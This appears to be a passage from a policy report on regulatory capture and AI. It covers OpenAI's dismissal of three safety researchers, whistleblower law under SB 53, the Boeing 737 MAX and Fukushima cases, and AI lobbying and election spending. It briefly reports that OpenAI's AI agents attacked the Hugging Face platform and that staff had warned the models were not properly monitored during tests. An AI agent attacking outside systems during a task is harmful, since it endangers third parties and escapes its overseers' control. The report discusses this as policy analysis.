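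Korbak and Balesni link their dismissals to their contact with Greenblatt. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let the nonprofit evaluator METR conduct a limited inquiry and assigned Korbak to work with it. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak messaged him on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app. Korbak said OpenAI told him he had "interacted with a third party through unsanctioned channels". Balesni had sent Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, and said he had permission to discuss it with him and had removed company secrets first. Both men said OpenAI's leaders cited their use of disappearing messages, which Korbak called a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

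Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI told her it had fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves the reason for her dismissal unclear.

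OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Its research leaders said in a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" the researchers had published, but they didn't say what it was. The spokeswoman said the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company and never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

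The two accounts are partly compatible. Someone can break a company's rules on messaging while doing what other safety researchers would regard as good practice. OpenAI also has a real interest in protecting its model designs. Even Anthropic, which has promised METR staff access similar to an employee's, excludes model designs from that access. But Balesni wrote that the three were fired for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*. There is too little public evidence to settle why they were fired. It would help to know whether OpenAI has ever fired anyone for using Signal with a friend or a recruiter.

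The researchers also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to host outside auditors and to state clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and was finalising contracts with assessors. As thezvi pointed out, the company would have said this whether or not it meant it, so clear written rules would be better evidence. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. His account is second-hand and he is a party to the dispute, but the fear is plausible even if OpenAI's reasons were good, because staff can't avoid a breach that nobody has described to them.

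On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three people it had dismissed had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). No outside body appears to have published findings on the dismissals.

### Who may an employee tell?

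California's SB 53 addresses part of the complaint in the 2024 letter. It protects employees of frontier developers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop these employees from reporting, or punish them for reporting, if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or that it has broken the Act. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway. The largest developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel.

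The law protects employees who report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. It doesn't list private evaluators or journalists. New York's general whistleblower law likewise covers reports to a supervisor or a public body.

Korbak and Balesni probably held jobs that SB 53 covers, but the law probably wouldn't protect messages to Greenblatt. A proposal about how the industry should design future models might not count as a report of specific danger either. AI safety researchers often check their thinking with people at other organisations, as academics do, but the law protects them mainly when they go to the state or up the chain of command. An engineer who asks METR for a second opinion before accusing an employer therefore takes a risk that they would avoid by going straight to the attorney general.

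### When staff and management disagree

Safety norms can differ within a company. In their letter to OpenAI, the House Democrats cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Staff may lack the influence to win such an argument. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Melissa Valentine of Stanford University gave the example of data scientists who had little power in a mixed team and had to compromise on practices they thought important. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School added that people stay silent because of hierarchy, or because they fear seeming incompetent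 or negative.

An outside regulator can give these employees another way to be heard and can get information from them. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quotes current and former employees who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and accuses OpenAI of withholding details of other incidents. The attorney general has invited anyone with relevant information to come forward. According to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI calls its response to such incidents "extensive and transparent" and says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

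Employees can therefore change a company's behaviour even if its executives don't share their norms. In the earlier invented example, a full investigation cost $10 million, more than the expected European fine, because the Commission had only a 1 in 200 chance of discovering an incomplete report. If there were a 1 in 20 chance that an employee would tell the Commission, the expected fine would rise to about $70 million, and a full investigation would be cheaper. But the company could lower the risk by letting fewer employees know about incidents, or by making them afraid to talk. That would probably cost less than a full investigation, which is one reason whistleblower protection matters to a regulator with few inspectors.

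Staff won't always side with the regulator. The university scientists fought rules that interfered with their experiments, and an AI researcher whose training run has to wait for an official's approval might react the same way. Employees who side with outsiders may also resign or be fired. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning about the race to build more powerful models, and OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang soon afterwards. If these departures continue, regulators may find more allies among former employees than current ones, and former employees know less about the newest models.

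## What happens when regulators adopt the industry's norms?

Regulators can adopt the norms of the industry they oversee, so an employee who takes a safety concern to a regulator may be wrong to assume that it is stricter than the company. Companies accept such a regulator's oversight easily because it requires little of them. On the four-level scale, a company in this position might count as complying in substance or even as going beyond the rule. Good relations between a company and its regulator are therefore ambiguous evidence, since either side may have moved towards the other's norms.

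### Why regulators move

Stigler's explanation was an exchange of favours. An industry wants things that only a government can provide, such as a rule that keeps out new competitors, and politicians want votes and campaign money. Suppose a licensing rule costs each of 10 million customers $10 a year, and five companies share the $100 million equally. Each company gains $20 million a year and will pay lobbyists to defend the rule, but hardly any customer will spend an afternoon fighting over $10. In this theory, officials' beliefs about safety make no difference.

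In Stigler's theory, companies want regulation because it protects them from rivals. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that most complaints about capture in recent decades have been about the reverse, where companies get a regulator to weaken its rules or stop enforcing them. They call this corrosive capture. This kind is more relevant to safety because a weak safety rule saves every company in the industry money.

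A regulator can also move towards the industry's norms without receiving any favours, because it depends on the industry for information. The companies know how their products work, and the agency may not have the staff to check what they tell it. American agencies have to consider everything that outsiders submit about a proposed rule. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argues that companies can use this duty to swamp an agency with technical detail, which she calls information capture. If a company submits 4,000 pages and a consumer group submits 20, an honest official with three weeks to read them will rely mostly on the company's facts.

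Cultural capture influences officials' sympathies. The law professor James Kwak developed the idea to explain why American financial regulators so often took the banks' side in the two decades before the 2007–2009 crisis. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes three ways it happens.

Shared identity can lead regulators to adopt an industry's norms, because people are quicker to trust members of their own group. In an experiment that Kwak cites, Swiss army trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than others, even though the army had assigned the platoons at random. Bank regulators had much stronger reasons to identify with bankers, because many officials moved between the agencies and the banks. In 2010, staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large bank, where an executive mistook a bank regulator for one of the visitors. "No, I'm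 one of you," the regulator told him.

Status matters because people tend to adopt the opinions of those they look up to, even on subjects where those people have no special knowledge. Before the financial crisis, bankers were rich and finance was glamorous. Nobel laureates also supported its mathematical models, so officials who couldn't follow the mathematics found the models hard to reject.

The third influence is relationships, because officials find it harder to hurt people they see regularly. They see far more of the industry than of the public. The head of the US agency that regulates derivatives estimated in 2011 that large institutions or corporations accounted for more than 90 percent of its 475 recent meetings. Steve Randy Waldman, a financial blogger, felt this effect himself when senior Treasury officials invited him to a meeting. He wrote that he had been "corrupted, a little"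 and had left with more sympathy for them.

These influences don't always favour industry. Kwak notes that people often join an environmental agency because they want to protect the environment, and that environmental groups can keep in regular contact with officials much as companies do.

The evidence for Kwak's theory is indirect. The experiments mostly involved small sums and people with no public duties, and he concedes that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided a policy. The officials may simply have found the banks' arguments convincing. For example, in the 1990s a federal bank regulator classified late fees on credit cards as interest, which freed national banks from many states' limits on those fees. An official could honestly believe that this would make credit cheaper for customers who paid on time. Kwak argues that an official who sees herself as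 a guardian of efficient markets will accept that argument more readily than one who sees herself as a defender of ordinary borrowers, even if both want borrowers to be better off.

### What would prove capture?

Carpenter and Moss think that people diagnose regulatory capture too easily. Critics often infer it when an industry benefits from a rule, but nearly every rule benefits somebody. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. The older the commission got, he wrote, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have cited this letter ever since as evidence that the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss object that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected.

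They ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. Set out what the public interest required, in a form that other people could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the rules or replaced both the rules and the agency. They suspect that weak capture is common, so evidence of some capture isn't a reason to abolish an agency.

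The requirement of intent excludes some of what worries Kwak. If officials come to think like bankers merely because they meet so many of them, and no bank planned it, Carpenter and Moss wouldn't call the result capture. The public would still be no safer than if a bank had planned it. We also can't infer much from a company's easy acceptance of oversight once the regulator's norm has moved toward the industry's, whoever caused the shift.

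### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a false sensor reading set off flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between its wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

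Boeing employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). American law allows the FAA to delegate such work, and since 2009 Boeing had run a unit of its own staff to do it. The unit had roughly 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw it had a few dozen. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to the unit, and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

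Boeing originally designed MCAS to move the horizontal part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees during unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 the company extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within about four seconds, so it rated a malfunction as less than catastrophic. American rules forbid aircraft designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe, but the lower rating made it seem acceptable for MCAS to rely on one sensor.

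Some people at Boeing had reason to doubt the assumption. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and described the result as catastrophic. An investigation published in 2020 by the US House transportation committee found that several Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the test but didn't tell the agency. According to the inspector general, FAA flight-test staff knew that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not. The FAA also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

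Boeing also argued to regulators that the software's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence, according to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026). But the MAX version differed in important ways that pilots didn't know about.

The FAA's written limit on acceptable risk stayed the same throughout. Before the crashes, however, the agency handed one certification plan after another to Boeing, which left the company to judge more of the evidence, and the FAA's own engineers lost track of a system that was becoming more dangerous. The agency's view of acceptable risk arguably changed after the first crash. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let it keep flying with a warning to pilots because it expected a fix within months. The risk over those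 months was much smaller than the lifetime figure suggests, but when a second aircraft crashed, several other regulators, including those of China and the European Union, grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

It is not clear whether this was capture. Congress had encouraged delegation, partly to get aircraft certified faster, and the industry had lobbied for it. That is some evidence of intent, but elected politicians may also have thought that delegation served the public. The concealment is also evidence against capture, since the agency couldn't have adopted the company's view of a test result it didn't know about. A review committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound.

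A different decision on the same aircraft fits the definition better, because the FAA knew about the danger and still sided with Boeing. FAA specialists wanted more protection for the MAX's rudder cables, which debris from a broken engine could cut. Boeing objected, and FAA managers overruled the specialists. The House committee treated this as a sign that the managers had grown too close to the company. However, the managers might have had good engineering reasons, and the staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report.

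The delegated employees also had divided loyalties, because they were supposed to apply the FAA's norms while Boeing paid their salaries and decided their promotions. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the House committee obtained, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

### Fukushima and the height of the wave

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami about 15 metres high flooded Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and knocked out nearly all its power. Three reactors melted down. An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and that the country's nuclear regulation was a typical example of regulatory capture.

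The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. The commission found that the agency lacked expertise and depended on the companies it regulated. The agency and the companies also had the same reasons to avoid new safety rules. If the agency required better protection, opponents of nuclear power could argue in court that the existing plants weren't safe, and operators might have to shut plants down to upgrade them.

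Officials had begun to borrow the industry's reasoning well before then. In the early 1990s, a separate government body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all electrical power. Under its guidelines, they didn't have to. According to the parliamentary commission, the safety body asked the power companies to write the explanation of why this rule, which saved them money, didn't need to change.

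The regulator's norm for tsunamis changed after 2002, when the safety agency accepted a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers for estimating how high a wave could be. The parliamentary commission found that power companies had been improperly involved in developing the method, and that the agency hadn't checked whether it was valid. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima Daiichi, used it to calculate a maximum of 5.7 metres and could then truthfully say that its plant met the accepted standard.

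Government seismologists, however, warned in the same year that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the ocean trench off Japan's north-eastern coast, including the part near Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO used this assumption to calculate a wave of up to 15.7 metres, but its managers asked the engineering society to study the matter further instead of building defences. TEPCO gave the safety agency the new figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

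The agency had known enough to act without that figure. The parliamentary commission found that both the agency and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami above ground level at the plant could cut off all its power. The agency also knew that TEPCO had taken no measures to prevent this, but gave the company no specific instruction to take any.

Fukushima comes closer than the MAX to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard. The power companies lobbied against stricter rules and helped write the tsunami method, and the regulator adopted their position. It is hardest to prove what the public interest required before anyone knew how high the wave would be. In 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives, and the courts doubted that the seismologists' estimate had been reliable enough to make such a tsunami foreseeable. But a safety regulator can reasonably demand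 protection on much weaker evidence than a criminal court needs to convict. The long power loss is also easier to judge than the wave, because a plant can prepare for a long outage without knowing what will cause it.

### Do inspectors who come from the industry go easier on it?

Capture may be less common than accidents make it look, because inquiries usually follow disasters and so miss agencies that got on well with an industry without one. Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite avoided this problem in *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992) by measuring the attitudes of ordinary inspectors of Australian nursing homes. The revolving door is the movement of staff between an agency and the industry it regulates, and is a common explanation for capture.

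The data showed three distinct kinds of captured attitude. Some inspectors identified with the industry, some sympathised with homes' problems in meeting the standards, and some weren't tough about enforcement. An inspector could therefore understand a manager's difficulties without going easy on the home.

Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes. A past job in the industry didn't predict the other two kinds of capture, identification and sympathy, but hoping for a future job there did. This could mean that inspectors adopt the views of companies they hope to join, or that inspectors who already like the industry want to work in it.

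Neither captured attitudes nor the revolving door explained much of how toughly nursing home inspectors enforced the rules. This is a problem for theories that sympathy for the industry leads directly to weak oversight. The finding may not apply everywhere, since these inspectors worked in teams and rated each home on a written list of standards, which left less room for personal sympathy. An FAA manager who decides whether rudder cables need more protection has more discretion and no such list.

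Makkai and Braithwaite also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency. An agency can therefore become softer even if none of its staff change their minds. To use invented figures, suppose half of an agency's recruits are tough, and that 20 percent of tough inspectors leave each year but only 10 percent of soft ones. If the agency replaces everyone who leaves, it will eventually have one tough inspector for every two soft ones.

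They concluded that capture depends more on an inspector's situation than on his background, and that banning movement between agency and industry is a flawed remedy. Later research on the revolving door partly supports this. *The revolving door* (Zheng, 2015) describes a growing number of studies that found no conclusive evidence of capture, or found that the revolving door led to more aggressive regulation. One proposed reason is that officials who enforce complicated rules strictly make their own expertise more valuable to future employers. This would encourage strict enforcement, but it would also give officials a reason to prefer complicated rules.

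### The case for staying close

Dorit Reiss, a law professor, argues that calling a close relationship between regulators and industry "capture" assumes that the results must be bad. In *The Benefits of Capture* (2012), Reiss points out that other researchers praise similar relationships as collaboration. Companies have information that nobody else has, and they are more willing to share it with a friendly regulator. They can also warn officials when a rule would backfire.

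Reiss's main example is the FAA, which since 1975 has let airlines and their staff report safety problems with a promise that they won't be punished, except in cases such as criminal behaviour. In 2001 it also promised not to use voluntary reports for punishment or release them to third parties under freedom of information law. One study put the total at around 900,000 reports, and the political scientist Russell Mills found a connection between the reports and the mandatory safety instructions the FAA later issued to airlines. Critics could still easily call this capture, since airlines escape penalties and the public can't read the reports. Reiss doesn't claim that the programmes caused the long fall in fatal accidents, because too much else changed.

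John Braithwaite (1994), in *Trust and Compliance*, used data on 410 Australian nursing homes and found that compliance improved more where inspectors saw the home as trustworthy. The inspectors did not trust every home, and they intervened more at those they considered untrustworthy. *Why openness with health inspectors pays*, also a study of 410 homes, found that better information from a home helped inspectors improve its care. Well-run homes were also more open to begin with, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from openness.

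### Telling useful closeness from capture

Southwest Airlines' overdue inspections show how closeness between the FAA and an airline can weaken oversight. An inspector had warned of cracks as early as 2003, according to Reiss, but the FAA's principal maintenance inspector was close to Southwest's senior managers and no action followed. FAA staff also told the airline about inspections in advance. Southwest reported the missed checks in 2007 through a voluntary disclosure programme.

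An observer could therefore look at what a regulator does with the information it gets. Voluntary reporting helps safety if the regulator uses the reports to order repairs, as the FAA often did. Southwest's disclosure spared the airline an immediate penalty, but the aircraft kept flying. It is a warning sign in itself if a regulator gives information to the company that it shouldn't have, such as advance notice of a surprise inspection.

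It also matters whether the regulator can reach a conclusion without relying on the company's work. Japan's safety agency had no tsunami estimate of its own to compare with the industry's, and the FAA engineers who reviewed the MAX lacked an up-to-date description of MCAS. Independent checks of a few of the most dangerous assumptions, such as the four seconds allowed for the pilots' response, might have been enough, and neither agency needed to repeat all the companies' calculations. The rating agencies that judged mortgage securities before 2008 had a similar weakness, although they were private companies.

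Disagreements inside the agency can also show whether it has adopted the industry's norms. If managers who overrule their technical staff nearly always do so in the company's favour, the managers have probably adopted those norms. Outsiders could check this using exit interviews with inspectors and a record of who overruled whom, with reasons that the agency wrote itself.

How often a regulator refuses approval is a less reliable sign. A company that knows its regulator well may fix a problem before it applies, so a strict regulator might rarely need to refuse an application. To tell this apart from capture, an observer would need to see earlier drafts of the company's application and check whether the regulator's questions had changed the design. Agencies seldom publish the drafts because companies regard them as confidential.

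## Are AI companies shaping the norms of their regulators?

AI companies try hard to influence the people who write AI rules, and they meet those people more often than anyone else does. It is much harder to show that they have changed the rules or what officials consider safe. Investigators of the 737 MAX and Fukushima could examine years of regulators' decisions, but the EU's AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only about four months. Most research on AI therefore covers an earlier stage, when politicians and officials were still deciding what to regulate.

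### What policy experts have noticed

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, conducted in January and February 2024. The experts included a congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. The interviewer showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

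| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Research money, computing power and jobs | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information, or releasing only the helpful parts | 9 |
| Status | Deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
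| Media capture | Sponsored articles, joint events and contacts with journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can read | 1 |

Some experts said that companies' voluntary safety policies had set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer complained that companies like to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating the military over its own statistics. But nobody said that regulators identified with the AI industry the way Kwak described regulators identifying with bankers.

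Most of the experts didn't think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They mainly worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

The number of experts who brought up a channel is weak evidence of how much it changes policy. Agenda-setting may have been mentioned most often partly because it covers almost any argument a company makes. The sample wasn't random, and Wei and colleagues didn't approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, who might have described meetings that achieved nothing. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture starts with establishing what the public interest requires. The experts would have found it hard to agree on this because they named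 14 different goals for AI regulation, although nearly all of the experts included preventing harm.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are much more alarmed. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they describe AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. They identified 27 patterns of corporate capture in news articles about large AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage is a good source for cataloguing methods of influence, but it is a poor measure of their success because officials who listen to a lobbyist and then ignore him rarely make the news.

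### Safety research as an argument against regulation

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use safety research to hold off binding rules. They are concerned with how this research affects the political debate, especially research on evaluations, the tests that companies run to find out what a model can do. They don't claim that the research fails to make AI safer.

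Companies describe these tests as rigorous enough to show when a model needs stronger safeguards, which makes voluntary frameworks look sufficient. They also describe the science of testing as young, which supports delaying legislation. Writing about a California bill in 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the immaturity of this science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Companies and governments then pay for more research, which makes the frameworks look more scientific while legislation is delayed. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land so that a wildfire has nothing to burn when it arrives.

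A test may be good enough to warn a company about its next model but too crude to write into a statute that will last ten years. This argument becomes suspicious if a company never says what evidence would be enough for a law. Anthropic supported a different California bill, SB 53, a year later, which suggests that it objected at least partly to the earlier bill's prescriptive content.

If the frameworks were meant to prevent legislation, they failed in California, New York and the EU. They may still have limited what the state laws require, since those laws leave so much to the companies' discretion.

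Officials sometimes repeat a company's description of its product as fact. Anthropic trains its models to follow a written set of principles, a method it calls Constitutional AI. According to Yew and Judge, the European Parliament's archive unit wrote that this method "ensures" that the AI follows the rules. No training method has been shown to do that reliably. This example is limited, however, because an archive unit doesn't regulate AI companies.

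### What companies put in writing

US agencies often invite public comments before they act. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used language models to extract the sources that each comment cited, then compared different kinds of commenter.

Companies cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. Comments from universities, civil society, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length, and universities cited about eight times as many research articles. If companies were using Wagner's information capture, we might instead expect them to supply the most technical evidence.

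Civil society groups also cite their own work. Of the 38 organisations that made 55 percent of all the self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses. But 64 percent of the research that businesses cited from their own work hadn't been peer reviewed when they submitted it, compared with 39 percent for universities.

These results don't rule out information capture. Wagner worried about volume, and comparing comments at equal length removes most of its effect. Tran and colleagues also left out reports that commenters had attached. Their business category covers companies of all kinds, so it reveals little about the handful that build frontier models. A developer that describes its unpublished tests may be giving an agency information that nobody else has, without citing anything.

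They couldn't measure whether the comments changed policy, and the earlier studies they review disagree about how much influence comments have. Some found that businesses had a disproportionate influence on final rules. But in a study of 854 federal rules, Alexander Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

Companies can also make their case in person. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024 and described the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. But people with industry backgrounds don't always take the industry's side. The witnesses at one of the hearings, "Insiders' Perspectives", included former OpenAI and Meta staff who wanted stricter oversight.

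### Lobbying and election money

Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent a record amount on federal lobbying between July and September 2026. Their filings show $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, or $5.79 million in total, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The $7.5 million in the headline comes from a watchdog group, and Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods.

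Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Its latest quarterly spending is about 42 times that amount. But AI developers are partly catching up with older technology companies. Apple spent $3.1 million in the same quarter of 2026, and Google regularly spends more than $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

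The lobbying filings list topics but don't necessarily reveal what a company asked for, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out. OpenAI, for instance, lobbied on antitrust protection for companies that share information. Such protection could help members of the Frontier Model Forum warn each other about dangers, but it could also shield cooperation that hurts their customers.

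Many of the organisations that lobby on AI aren't developers. More than 500 organisations lobbied on AI in the first half of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). Those that filed in 2023 included the recording industry, which has its own disputes with AI companies, and AARP, which represents older Americans and was concerned about age discrimination in hiring.

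Election spending is much larger. By November 2025, the super PAC Leading the Future had raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025). Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. Meta had set up two super PACs of its own. These figures predate most of the 2026 campaign, so the final totals are probably higher.

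Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation. This is an exaggeration, since Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. That amount was still far less than Leading the Future had already raised.

Leading the Future's first named target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. A campaign like this could work even if its target wins, by deterring other legislators. Suppose ten legislators are considering sponsoring AI bills and see a colleague face millions of dollars in hostile advertising. If three of them quietly drop their bills, the industry has changed policy without a recorded vote.

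### Staff who change employers

Carnegie's November 2026 report on California's law names 18 writers and advisers, including Ziosi. According to its notes, several have changed jobs since working on it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic and Dean Ball is at OpenAI. Michael Chen has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, the agency that receives incident reports under SB 53. Two others went to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work.

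These moves show that governments, companies and funders recruit from the same small group of experts. Anthropic and the state agency each gain someone who knows how the law's advisers think. But the moves don't show that anyone softened a recommendation in the hope of a job. To establish that, we would need to know when the job discussions began and whether the person's drafts changed afterwards. Makkai and Braithwaite's nursing home study also found that hopes of an industry job explained little about enforcement.

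Companies may also hire people who already agree with them. Ball argued against a centralised government regulator in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) before he joined OpenAI, so the job can't have been the original source of that view, though it may give the view more influence.

Cédric O is a clearer example of someone whose position changed. As a senior French official, he was known for criticising the technology industry. After co-founding the AI company Mistral, he lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act, according to Wei and colleagues. He may have sincerely come to believe that strict rules would hurt European start-ups, but his new job gave him an incentive to believe it.

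Companies can also gain better access to officials by hiring their former colleagues. One expert told Wei and colleagues that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had gone to work for Microsoft. Microsoft later became the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The extra seat is evidence of access, but it doesn't show that Microsoft got the policy it wanted.

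### Do safety non-profits depend on the companies they judge?

Critics accuse AI safety non-profits of depending on the companies they are supposed to judge. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, help pay for the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to independent researchers. Yew and Judge worry that research paid for this way may make companies look well scrutinised without exposing the flaws in their models.

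Researchers and evaluators can depend on AI companies without receiving grants from them. Academics often need a company's computing power to study large models, which encourages them to choose projects the company finds useful. Non-profit evaluators need access to unreleased models, and a company that gives them access once can refuse it the next time. Philanthropic money isn't always separate from the industry either. For example, Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main funder, was an early investor in Anthropic.

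Some non-profits have tried to limit the problem. METR, for example, says it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free model access and computing credits from them. Defenders can argue that a non-profit with some access learns more than one with none, and that its reputation depends on being willing to publish bad news. This defence is stronger when the non-profit can publish without the company's approval.

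Company funding can bias a field even if every researcher in it is honest. The former congressional staffer in Wei and colleagues' study said that companies often support people who already agree with them, so they don't need to pay anyone to change their mind. Suppose five researchers think governments should rely on model tests, and five think governments should make companies pay for any harm. If companies fund only the first group, and each of its members trains one student, officials looking for advice will soon find ten experts on testing and five on liability, even though nobody has changed their opinion.

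### Influence that isn't capture

Regulators can't write good rules without technical knowledge, and companies hold much of it. The former staffer also said that congressional offices with more technical expertise were less likely to propose the most extreme rules. A critic might call this capture because companies pay for some of these technical posts, but staff who understand how developers train models may also oppose a rule because it wouldn't work. One way to distinguish capture from expertise is to check whether the same staff point out loopholes that benefit companies.

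Companies can also warn that a regulator would be captured because they don't want to be regulated, a tactic that a LessWrong post calls *reverse regulatory capture*. Not everyone who gives this warning represents industry. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that large technology companies would shape any rules written specially for AI, so courts should mostly rely on existing law on matters such as fraud and harm. His proposal would protect the public from badly captured rules, but it would also give companies that oppose new AI rules much of what they want.

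Officials may sincerely fear losing to China and favour weak rules without being lobbied. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that since 2022 many policymakers have come to believe that removing safety oversight will make their country more secure by helping it win the AI race. But companies also encourage the fear of losing to China, and Leading the Future claimed that Bores's bill would help China win. It is hard to know whether officials got the idea from companies or companies repeat it because officials already believe it.

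### Has company influence changed the rules?

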